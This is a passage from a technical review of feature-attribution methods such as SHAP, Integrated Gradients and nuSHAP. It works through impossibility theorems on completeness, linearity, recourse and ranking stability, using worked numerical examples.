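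Létoffé and colleagues also require the scores to work for outputs without a numerical order, such as animal species, and not to depend on the numbers assigned to the other outputs. Raising $f(0,0)$ from 4 to 400 changes the SHAP scores from 0 and −0.5 to −49.5 and −50, but leaves the corrected scores at 1 and 0.

This independence is a drawback when the size of the output matters. Let $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1, and explain the input $(1,1)$. With a tolerance below 1, neither feature is sufficient alone, so each scores ½, even though $x_1$ can change the output 100 times as much as $x_2$. With a tolerance of at least 1 but less than 100, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Corrected scores therefore depend on the user's tolerance, much as SHAP scores depend on the baseline. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or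 lowered the output.

Létoffé and colleagues also propose a milder change, which recodes each output as 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 otherwise, then runs ordinary SHAP. On six small decision trees with more than two classes, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, and the recoded version never did. But recoding doesn't help when the model already has only two outputs, because it either changes nothing or swaps the 0s and 1s, so the four-feature decision tree would keep its misleading ranking.

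### The cost of checking for sufficiency

Exact corrected scores can be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. For a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees, algorithms can compute exact SHAP scores in polynomial time if the features are independent. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that any score that is zero only for irrelevant features would also determine which features are relevant, and deciding relevance is NP-complete for this class. Létoffé and colleagues prove that corrected scores are indeed NP-hard to compute for such circuits, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Given a complete table of the model's outputs, the calculation takes time polynomial in the table's size, but the table doubles in size with each added binary feature.

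The group's software, nuSHAP, avoids the exact calculation. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes how the software draws random orders of the features and records which feature completes a sufficient set in each. It checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs rather than every possible input. A set counts as sufficient if no sampled input matches $x$ on those features but has a different prediction. The result is rigorous for the sample but may not hold for the model over all inputs.

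Sparse data can make this check too easy to pass. If no other sampled input shares any of $x$'s exact values, all features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in conditional SHAP scores. As a similar remedy, nuSHAP lets the user treat nearby values as equal.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular data sets and MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. With SHAP features ranked by absolute score, the average overlap ranged from 0.00 on MNIST to 0.84 on the iris flower data set. They summarise this as "essentially no correlation", which is accurate for MNIST but not for the iris data. Part of the range is due to chance, since two random rankings of four iris features overlap more than two random rankings of a digit's 784 pixels. The comparison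 also cannot show which ranking is better, because there is no independent right answer to check them against.

nuSHAP took 49 seconds per MNIST image on average, against 281 for SHAP, but was slower on several small data sets. As of April 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still listed exact computation as an open problem.

### Scores built from minimal sufficient sets

Other researchers score features directly from the list of minimal sufficient sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than \$50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all of these conditions, the minimal sufficient sets are age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

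They propose three scores. The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. The Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but weights each set by one divided by its size. The Responsibility index is one divided by the size of the smallest such set. The table also shows the corrected SHAP scores for the same applicant.

| Feature | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility | Corrected SHAP |
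|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |

All four methods give irrelevant features a score of zero, but they disagree about the relevant ones, so relevance alone does not determine a ranking. The scores also don't measure local responsiveness. This applicant qualifies in three separate ways, so changing any single feature would not lead to a rejection.

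Each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can satisfy one natural combination of axioms: a feature's score depends only on the minimal sufficient sets that contain it, irrelevant features score zero, and the scores always sum to 1. If $\{1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, feature 1 must score 1. If $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are both minimal sufficient sets, feature 1 must still score 1, because the sets that contain it are the same. Feature 2 must score 1 for the same reason, so the scores sum to 2. Corrected SHAP scores sum to 1, so a feature's score has to depend on sets that exclude it. For example, the applicant's credit score gets 5/12, but it would get 1 if it were the bank's only criterion.

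Biradar and colleagues also tested the three indices on models that use Slack and colleagues' attack to hide discrimination from SHAP. In a model of criminal risk that relied on race when inputs were realistic, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of the test cases, and the three indices did so for 87% to 95%. In a similar credit model that relied on gender, SHAP never ranked gender first, and the indices did for at least 87% of cases. These tests are better than the comparison of rankings because the researchers built in the discrimination and so knew the right answer. But the experiment did not include conditional SHAP scores, which avoid artificial inputs and might resist the attack too.

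## The theorem that complete and linear attributions cannot settle local questions

The failures described so far involve particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result about local responsiveness, the effect of a small change in one feature. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the interventional form of SHAP. They posted the first version in December 2022, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in January 2024.

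Completeness has its usual meaning here, but linearity has a narrow one. In an additive model, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function, input value and baseline values. For example, the score of $x_1$ in $2x_1 + 2x_2$ must equal its score in the one-feature model $2x_1$.

### Local questions as hypothesis tests

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a slight increase in feature $j$ would raise or lower a model's output. The analyst knows the input $x$, the baseline and every feature's score, but cannot run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test between two descriptions of the model's behaviour within a distance $\delta$ of $x$. Let $F_0$ be the set of models that fit the first description (for example, the output rises with $x_j$) and $F_1$ the set that fit the second (the output falls).

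The analyst needs a rule for turning scores into a verdict. Let $h(s)$ be the probability of concluding "falling" after seeing the list of scores $s$. A rule that never uses chance has only the values 0 and 1, but the framework also allows rules that sometimes toss a coin. Writing $\Phi(f)$ for the scores of model $f$ at $x$, the two measures of success are

$$\text{true positive rate} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[ 1 - h(\Phi(f)) \bigr] .$$

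The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all models in the set, so both rates are worst cases. The true positive rate is the rule's probability of being correct on the falling model where that probability is lowest, and the true negative rate is the same for rising models. A deterministic rule that classifies a million rising models correctly and one incorrectly has a true negative rate of 0.

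An analyst who ignored the scores and concluded "falling" with probability $p$ would have a true positive rate of $p$ and a true negative rate of $1-p$, which always add up to 1. For example, always concluding "falling" gives rates of 1 and 0, and flipping a fair coin gives a half for each. A perfect test would have both rates equal to 1, for a total of 2.

The main results, Theorems 3.3 and 3.4, establish that for complete and linear attributions no rule can do better than

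$$\text{true negative rate} \le 1 - \text{true positive rate} .$$

If a rule is right at least 90% of the time about every falling model, there are rising models about which it is right at most 10% of the time, or arbitrarily close to 10%. Guessing "falling" with probability 0.9 gives the same guarantee without using the scores, so in this sense the scores do no better than guessing.

### The two assumptions

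The first assumption is that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$. This means that a single baseline must have $b_j$ more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$, while background data must have at least some rows that far away. Most background samples easily meet this condition, since they cover the range of the data and the question concerns a small change.

The theorem needs this assumption because a nearby baseline can reveal the local behaviour. If the input is 0, the neighbourhood is $[-1,1]$ and the baseline is 0.5, a model that rises as $t$ scores $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ and one that falls as $-t$ scores 0.5, so the sign of the score shows whether the model rises or falls. But a nearby baseline does not always reveal this, since both models score 0 if the background rows average to the input.

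The theorem would therefore not apply if every baseline came from inside the neighbourhood, but this might not solve the problem. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give nearby background points more weight, but the theorem still applies if distant points keep some weight.

The second assumption is that the class of possible models contains enough piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. The class must include models that follow either of the two behaviours near $x$ and then bend outside the neighbourhood. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Many are built from units that compute $\max(0, t)$, which is flat up to zero and then rises, and adding a multiple of $\max(0, t-1)$ to a function bends it at $t = 1$ without changing it for smaller $t$.

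Models built from decision trees don't fit this description literally because their outputs change in steps. A similar argument works for them, with a jump outside the neighbourhood instead of a bend.

### The proof with one feature

Suppose a model $f$ has one feature, with input 0, neighbourhood $[-1,1]$ and baseline 3. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at $f(0) - f(3)$. Three such models illustrate the problem.

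| Model | Formula | Behaviour between −1 and 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $t - 2.5\max(0, t-1)$ | Rises as $t$ | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B | $-t + 0.5\max(0, t-1)$ | Falls as $-t$ | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C | $t + \max(0, t-1)$ | Rises as $t$ | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Model A rises to 1 at $t = 1$, then falls to −2 at the baseline. Model B falls the whole way, more slowly after $t = 1$, and also reaches −2 at the baseline. Their scores are equal even though their local behaviours are opposite. Seeing the outputs at the input and the baseline would not help the analyst distinguish the models, because those outputs are equal too.

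An analyst who sees a score of 2 concludes "falling" with the same probability $q = h(2)$ whichever model produced the score. This verdict is right for B, so the true positive rate is at most $q$. It is wrong for A, so the true negative rate is at most $1-q$. The two rates therefore add up to at most 1.

Conversely, models A and C are identical throughout the neighbourhood, yet the score is 2 for one and −5 for the other. A change in the score, or even in its sign, is therefore not evidence of a change in local behaviour.

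The same construction works for any local behaviour and any baseline distribution with weight outside the neighbourhood. Start with a function $g$ that has the desired behaviour near $x$, and add a term that is zero inside the neighbourhood and grows outside it:

$$f_c(t) = g(t) + c\,\max(0,\, |t - x| - \delta) .$$

By completeness, the score is

$$g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g(B)] - c\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, |B - x| - \delta)\bigr] .$$

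The last expectation is positive because $B$ sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood. It must also be finite, which it always is with a finite background sample. We can therefore give the model any score by varying $c$, without changing its behaviour near $x$. In particular, we can choose values of $c$ that give a rising model and a falling model the same score, and the argument about $q$ applies again.

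How sharply the model has to bend depends on the background data. Suppose the model rises as $t$ near the input and the feature must score 2. If the baseline is always 3, the model's output at 3 has to be −2. If nine tenths of the background rows are at 0 and one tenth at 3, that output has to be −20, which takes a much sharper bend. The theorem covers both cases because it puts no limit on steepness.

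The failure still occurs when the output is restricted to a range, such as the probabilities between 0 and 1 that many classifiers output. Multiplying the outputs of models A and B by 0.1 and adding 0.5 keeps them between 0.3 and 0.6 for inputs from −1 to 3. The feature's attribution is then 0.2 in both models, but one model still rises where the other falls.

### How linearity carries the proof to many features

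With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Linearity supplies the rest for additive models. If $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, the score of feature $j$ must equal its score in the one-feature model $g_j$, and completeness fixes that score:

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(B_j)] .$$

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients gave this same formula for additive models. Here it follows from completeness and linearity alone, so it holds for any other method that has both properties.

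Each feature's function can now be bent outside its own neighbourhood to give that feature a chosen score without changing the others. For example, with two features, the input $(0,0)$ and the baseline $(3,3)$, using A or B for each feature gives four models. Near the input, these rise in both features, fall in both, or rise in one and fall in the other, yet all four have scores of 2 and 2. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ such models, so even the whole list of scores doesn't help an analyst tell them apart.

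None of these models contains an interaction, and the proof works whether or not the features are correlated. It also uses exact scores, so the result does not depend on sampling error. For additive models like these, Bordt and von Luxburg showed that interventional Shapley values recover each feature's curve up to a constant. That recovery requires scores at many inputs, whereas the theorem concerns the scores at a single input. At $t = 0.5$, model A would score 2.5 and model B 1.5, which would distinguish the two. But calculating those scores requires running the model at 0.5, and its output there is enough to answer the question without them.

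Both properties are necessary for the theorem. The gradient is linear in this sense, because the slope in $x_j$ of an additive model depends only on $g_j$, but it isn't complete. A method that is complete but not linear could give every feature except the last its slope at $x$, and give the last feature whatever remains of $f(x) - f(b)$. The last score would have no clear meaning, but the example shows that completeness alone does not rule out local information when there are two or more features.

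The conditional form of SHAP is not linear in this sense when features depend on one another. In the earlier example of $f = x_1$ with two identical features, it gave half the credit to $x_2$, whose own function is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cover the interventional form and leave the conditional one to future work. With only one feature the two forms coincide, so conditional scores cannot distinguish A from B either. It remains an open question whether dependence between features could make conditional scores more informative about local behaviour.

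### Recourse and features the model should ignore

Bilodeau and colleagues derive consequences for two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, advice on which feature to change, and in which direction, to get a different decision.

Suppose the output is an applicant's risk score and the feature is the length of the loan, measured in years from the term the applicant requested. The baseline is a loan three years longer. A longer loan could plausibly raise the risk, because more can go wrong, or lower it, because the monthly payments are smaller. One bank uses model A and another uses model B, and both report a score of 2 for the loan's length. Adding one year raises the risk score by 1 at the first bank and lowers it by 1 at the second. Because the two banks report the same score, any rule for turning scores into advice must give the same advice at both, and it will be wrong at one of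 them.

The attribution score does correctly predict the effect of one change. Extending the loan by the full three years lowers the risk score by 2 at either bank, because that change takes the feature to its baseline value. With background data instead of a single baseline, the attribution score is an average over many different changes, so it no longer predicts the effect of even this one.

Scores are no better at identifying which feature to change, since features with equal slopes can have very different scores.

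The other use is checking whether a model relies on something it should ignore, often called a spurious feature. A model that diagnoses disease from scans, for instance, should not respond to the scanner's brightness setting. The two hypotheses are now that the output is flat in this feature near $x$ and that it varies. Consider two more models with the same input and baseline as before:

$$-\max(0,\, t-1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad t - 1.5\max(0,\, t-1) .$$

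The first is flat between −1 and 1 but falls to −2 at the baseline, so it scores 2. The second rises by 1 between 0 and 1, then returns to 0 at the baseline, so it scores 0. An auditor who read a score of 0 as "ignored" and any other score as "used" would be wrong about both.

The auditor can do somewhat better by asking whether the model uses the feature anywhere. If it never does, the feature's interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores are both exactly 0, so a nonzero score, calculated exactly, proves that the model uses the feature. But concluding "used" whenever the score is not 0 has, in the worst case, a true negative rate of 1 and a true positive rate of 0, because the second model above uses the feature and the score is still 0. The rates again add up to 1, the same as for an auditor who always concludes "ignored" without looking. "No better than guessing" refers to worst-case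 guarantees, and a method can fail by that standard while still being informative about many models.

### A study that read scores near zero as "no effect"

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer study by Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (*Nature*, 2021), as an example of researchers drawing this kind of conclusion. Clinical trials admit only patients who meet certain criteria, such as limits on laboratory results. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues examined whether trials of lung cancer drugs could relax these criteria without changing the trials' results. They used the records of 61,094 patients, according to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022).

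The outcome was the hazard ratio, which is the rate of death in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that each criterion's Shapley value was the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, over all combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues took a value near zero to mean that the criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio.

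The theorem does not strictly apply to this study. Its proof requires features that can take many values, so that the model can behave one way near the input and another way further from it. Here each feature has only two possible values, because a trial either imposes a criterion or doesn't, so there is nothing between the input and the baseline. If the criteria did not interact, each Shapley value would be exactly the effect of adding or dropping that criterion.

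Interactions can still make the reading wrong. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two criteria, 0.70 with either one alone, and 0.80 with both. Each criterion lowers the ratio by 0.10 if it comes first and raises it by 0.10 if it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Yet dropping either criterion from a trial that uses both would change the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70. A near-zero value shows only that the effects average to about zero. A researcher would have to check the individual combinations to learn whether each effect was small.

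The study's practical conclusion is better supported than its individual scores because the researchers also simulated trials with relaxed criteria. Relaxing the criteria roughly doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports a 0.05 increase instead.) Simulating a trial directly measures the effect of the change, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a Shapley value.

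*Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation study of the same disease for a different claim, that hazard ratios varied little across combinations of criteria. This is stronger than a claim about averages, because if the ratio is nearly the same for every combination, no criterion can have a large effect in any of them.

### Why the gradient passes for small enough changes

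The gradient uses no baseline, so bending the model far from the input cannot affect it. At $t = 0$ the slope is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so an analyst who sees the slopes can tell the models apart with certainty. Because both models are straight throughout $[-1,1]$, the slope also gives the exact effect of any step within that range. Bilodeau and colleagues show in Propositions 3.5 and 3.6 that the gradient passes tests of local behaviour when the change is small enough.

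The reason is the definition of a derivative. For a smooth model with slope $m$ at $x$, a step $t$ changes the output by

$$f(x+t) - f(x) = m t + \text{remainder},$$

and the remainder shrinks faster than $t$ does. If $m$ is not zero, the first term is larger than the remainder for every sufficiently small step, so the sign of the slope correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall.

How small the step has to be depends on the model. Take $f(t) = t - kt^2$, which has slope 1 at $t = 0$ for every $k$. A positive step raises the output only if it is shorter than $1/k$. With $k = 1$, a step of 0.02 raises the output by about 0.02. With $k = 100$, the same step lowers it by 0.02.

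The proof of Proposition 3.5 avoids this problem because the size of the neighbourhood is chosen after the model. If the analyst has to fix the step before the model is chosen, and the model can bend freely inside the neighbourhood, the gradient has the same weakness as SHAP. The models with $k = 1$ and $k = 100$ have the same slope at 0 but respond in opposite directions to a step of 0.02, so no rule that uses only that slope can predict both responses correctly.

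A bound on curvature lets us calculate which step sizes the guarantee covers. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the remainder is at most $Mt^2/2$, and the sign of the slope correctly predicts the direction of change for steps shorter than $2|m|/M$. In the example, $M = 2k$, so this limit is again $1/k$. Anyone advising an applicant to make a change of a given size therefore needs to know something about the model's curvature.

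A slope of zero also doesn't determine how the output changes nearby. The functions $t^2$, $-t^2$ and 0 all have slope zero at $t = 0$, but moving away from that point in either direction increases the first, decreases the second and leaves the third unchanged. For a piecewise linear model, a slope of zero does mean that the output is flat nearby, unless the input is exactly at a bend, where the slope may not exist.

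For a given smooth model, the slope becomes a more accurate guide as the neighbourhood around the input shrinks. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not improve a complete and linear score, because the baseline stays outside it and the model has more room to change between the neighbourhood and the baseline.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Completeness and linearity are compatible, since interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients each have both properties. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from such scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misdescribes the theorem as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist".

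The word "linearity" may contribute to such confusion, because it is also a common name for additivity. Sarpong and Commey use it in this sense in a comparison table that marks exact Shapley values, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP as both complete and linear. But additivity alone does not meet the theorem's requirement. For a fixed data distribution, conditional SHAP is additive, yet it can give credit to a feature whose own function is zero.

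The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they cannot change slope outside the neighbourhood, as the second assumption requires. The score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, so an analyst who knows the input and the baseline can divide the score by $x_j - b_j$ to recover the slope $w_j$. For $2x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(3,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the scores were 6 and 2, and $6/3$ and $2/1$ both give the slope of 2. The division fails for any feature whose baseline value equals its input value.

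Weaker restrictions on the model recover part of the information. Suppose the analyst knows that the output either never falls or never rises as $x_j$ increases, whatever values the other features take. All nonzero marginal contributions of that feature against a single baseline then have the same sign, so the analyst can tell the direction from a nonzero Shapley value. This assumption rules out model A, whose output rises and then falls. The Shapley value still doesn't determine the slope at $x$, because the output could be flat near $x$ and change only further away.

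The theorem also doesn't show how common the bad cases are. The proof needs only one model of each kind with matching scores, and those models need not resemble any that a company would train. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result and experiments with trained models, which are relevant to that question.

A method that falls outside the theorem's conditions can still be uninformative. For example, a method that gives every feature a score of zero is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its scores are useless. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem correctly and argues that the theorem does not apply to the method it presents. That method ranks a language model's internal components, such as its neurons, by learning which ones to keep to preserve the model's behaviour when the others take their values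 from a different input.

One of their two reasons is that only the order of the components matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. This reason is not enough on its own. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a ranking of features by SHAP score either, but the theorem still applies to that ranking because it covers any conclusion computed from SHAP scores.

Their other, better reason is that the user chooses a loss and training adjusts the scores to minimise it, so the method works directly on a stated task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. Arora and colleagues also prove that, after one step of basic gradient descent, the expected scores are those of a version of Integrated Gradients with the average subtracted. Subtracting an average cannot add information about the model, so any gain over Integrated Gradients must come mainly from the training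 that follows.

The trained version had the best average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests whether the highest-ranked components are enough to preserve a behaviour. The result is good evidence that optimising for a task improves performance on it, but it doesn't show how the model's output would respond to a small change in one component, because neither the training objective nor the benchmark measures that response.

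## Conflicts between completeness, stability and useful advice

The hypothesis-testing theorem limits what an analyst can infer from complete and linear scores. Four more theorems show that other properties people want from an attribution cannot always be combined. Three concern explanations of a single prediction, and the fourth concerns feature rankings across many retrained models.

### Completeness and the pieces of a piecewise linear model

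Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs fall into regions within which the output has fixed slopes and a fixed intercept. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret prove that no attribution for piecewise linear models can satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. An attribution has weak dependence if its scores within a region depend only on the slopes and intercept, not on where in the region the input lies. The gradient has this property.

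Under the usual definition of completeness, the two properties conflict even for $f(t) = 2t$. Against a baseline of 0, the score must be 6 at $t = 3$ and 8 at $t = 4$, although both inputs lie on the same line. Srinivas and Fleuret use a weaker definition, which calls an attribution complete if the difference in output can be calculated from the input, the baseline and the scores at both. The slope satisfies this definition for $2t$, because $2 \times (4 - 0) = 8$.

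It fails when the model bends. Compare

$$f(t) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(t) = t + 2\max(0,\, t-1) - 2\max(0,\, t-2) .$$

The function $g$ has slope 3 between 1 and 2 and slope 1 everywhere else. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 3, $f$ rises by 3 and $g$ rises by 5. Both functions have slope 1 at the baseline and at the input, so no formula that uses only those slopes can give the correct rise for both. The functions differ in their intercept, since $g(t) = t + 2$ beyond $t = 2$.

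The general proof is a counting argument. A linear piece in $d$ features has $d$ slopes and one intercept, but an attribution has only $d$ scores, so two different pieces must share the same scores. Completeness would then require those scores to give the correct output for both pieces throughout the region, which is impossible because the pieces differ. The counting step needs an unstated assumption, for instance that the scores vary continuously with the slopes and the intercept. Otherwise an attribution could encode two numbers in one score by interleaving their digits, though that score would be useless as a measure of importance.

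Under the weaker definition, the conflict disappears if the input and the baseline lie on the same piece or if the network has no bias terms (the constants added inside its units).

Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to score the bias terms as well as the features. For a network built from units that compute $\max(0,t)$, with bias terms $\beta_k$, they show that

$$f(x) = \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k \beta_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial \beta_k} .$$

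Without bias terms, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the output must equal the first sum. A bias term acts like the weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the same rule extends to the second sum. For $g$ at $t = 3$, the input contributes 3 and the bias terms, −1 and −2, contribute −2 and 4, for a total of 5. For $f$, the only contribution is the input's 3.

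The extra terms account for the whole output, but they belong to units inside the network, so they would mean little to a loan applicant. For questions about small changes, the slopes alone are enough. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into a single map with one score per pixel, and they acknowledge that such a map again cannot have both properties. The best way to combine the terms depended on the test. Taking absolute values worked well when they removed pixels to see how the output changed, but poorly when the task was to turn an image of an 8 into a 3, where the signs matter.

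### Advice that has to switch direction

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, examine attributions that people use as advice. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get the desired result by changing their input by at most a distance $\delta$, the scores point in a direction that leads to that result. They also want the attribution to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. They prove that, under mild conditions on what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

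Suppose a bank has one loan product for terms of up to four years and another for terms of six years or more. It approves a request for $t$ years if

$$f(t) = |t - 5| - 1$$

is at least 0. Applicants can change the term they request by up to 1.2 years. Someone who asked for 5.5 years can reach 6 but not 4, so the score must be positive, meaning "longer". Someone who asked for 4.5 years can reach 4 but not 6, so the score must be negative, meaning "shorter". A continuous score that is negative at 4.5 and positive at 5.5 must be zero somewhere in between. More precisely, the zero must lie between 4.8 and 5.2, because everyone below 4.8 needs a negative score and everyone above 5.2 a positive one. But applicants between 4.8 and 5.2 can reach both products, and a score of zero gives them no advice at all.

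In this example the conflict arises only when applicants can change the term by at least one year but less than two. If they could change it by only 0.8 years, those near the middle could reach neither product, and a score of zero would not harm them. If they could change it by two years, every rejected applicant could reach the longer product, so the advice could always be "longer".

Fokkema and colleagues give the method full access to the model, so their result has a different source from the hypothesis-testing theorem, in which the analyst sees only the scores. Their result applies only to some models, but they expect most non-trivial models to cause the problem, including linear models with an added quadratic term.

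A continuous method must give bad advice for at least some of these models. With a one-year loan as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the loan's length a score of $f(t) - f(1) = |t - 5| - 4$, which is negative for every rejected applicant. Read as advice, a negative score means the applicant should ask for a shorter loan, which is wrong for anyone who asked for more than 5.2 years. Reading the scores in some other way would not avoid the theorem, because any continuous rule that turns scores into directions produces another continuous attribution, to which the theorem also applies.

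Fokkema and colleagues take their example from van Erven's attempts to get a profile picture accepted for a Dutch railway card. They built a toy checker that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two other methods gave almost uniform maps. Changing the picture as the maps indicated would not have increased the contrast, but darkening the background would have worked.

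They suggest two main ways to avoid the conflict. One is to restrict the model so that the acceptance region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Each applicant then has a single nearest acceptable input, which moves continuously as the applicant's own input moves. The bank in the example does not meet this condition, though it would if it offered only the short-term product. Few complex models would meet it either.

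The other approach is to report every direction that works. Applicants below 4.8 years would see "shorter", those between 4.8 and 5.2 would see both options, and those above 5.2 would see "longer". The list still changes at 4.8 and 5.2, but neighbouring applicants always have at least one option in common. If the bank must give a single piece of advice, Fokkema and colleagues would put valid recourse ahead of continuity. That seems right because, although an abrupt switch at five years would give two similar applicants opposite advice, the advice would work for both.

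### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Fokkema and colleagues take one use of attributions as given. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) instead compares what different methods approximate. It shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model, and that they differ in which inputs they use for the fit and how they measure its error. The gradient uses a vanishingly small region around the input. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated Gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, and KernelSHAP uses copies of the input with some features set to their baseline values.

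The curve $t(4-t)$ from earlier shows the consequence. Its slope at $t = 3$ is −2, but Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both give a score of 3 against a baseline of 0, which corresponds to an average slope of 1 between $t = 0$ and $t = 3$. Each slope defines a line through $(3,3)$.

| | Output at 3.1 | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.79 | 0 |
| Line with the gradient's slope, −2 | 2.8 | 9 |
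| Line with the average slope, 1 | 3.1 | 0 |

For a small step, the gradient's line is almost exact, while the line from Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP slopes the wrong way. The gradient's line is badly wrong at the baseline, where the other line is exact.

Han and colleagues generalise this in their "no free lunch" theorem. Let $D$ be the largest error that the best linear approximation makes over the range of possible inputs. For $t(4-t)$ between 0 and 4, the best line is the constant 2, and $D = 2$. Any line a method returns is wrong by at least $D$ at some input, because otherwise it would be better than the best line. The explanation performs badly in any neighbourhood that includes this input. The same proof works for other classes of simple models. If the original model is itself in the class, then $D = 0$ and the theorem does not guarantee any error.

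This result is modest because it means only that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, and the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one that no user cares about. Han and colleagues' experiments are more useful because they involve neighbourhoods that researchers use. The team trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and used each method to identify the features that mattered least for 100 predictions. They then changed those features and measured how much the output moved, scoring a method higher if it moved less. KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods did best when the team set the features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead. A researcher can therefore determine which method does best by choosing how to perturb the inputs.

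Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood first and then using the method that fits it. They also propose testing whether a method recovers the original model when that model is simple enough. For $2x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(3,1)$, the gradient passes because it returns the coefficients, 2 and 2. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline fail because they return 6 and 2. For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradient-like methods, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. But this test assumes that the user wants slopes rather than a comparison with the baseline.

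### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker and colleagues ask a question about many models at once. Data scientists often rank features by their average absolute SHAP score over a large number of inputs, which gives a global ranking for a model. If they retrain the model with a different random seed, the ranking may change. Caraker and colleagues want a ranking to have three properties:

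- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher global score than another, the ranking puts that feature ahead.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one ahead of the other. This has nothing to do with scores that sum to a difference in output.

They prove that no ranking has all three if two features can come out in either order, which they call the Rashomon property. The argument takes four lines:

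1. One model, $f$, gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, and another, $f'$, gives $k$ a higher score than $j$.
2. A complete ranking puts one of them ahead, say $j$.
3. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ ahead for $f'$.
4. Because it is faithful, it must put $k$ ahead for $f'$, which is a contradiction.

For example, two features might always be equal, with value 1 or −1 with equal probability. The models $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$ make identical predictions on this data, so training could produce either. The global interventional scores are 0.6 and 0.4 for the first model, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. The global conditional scores are 0.5 for both features in both models, which avoids the conflict here. When the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, conditional scores can also rank them differently in the two models. Caraker and colleagues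 argue that switching to conditional SHAP does not help if the features have equal effects, but their experiments on this point used the SHAP software's interventional mode.

Correlation makes a ranking of features unstable only when the features are also similar in importance. In a set of Lending Club loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age's score was about three times as high.

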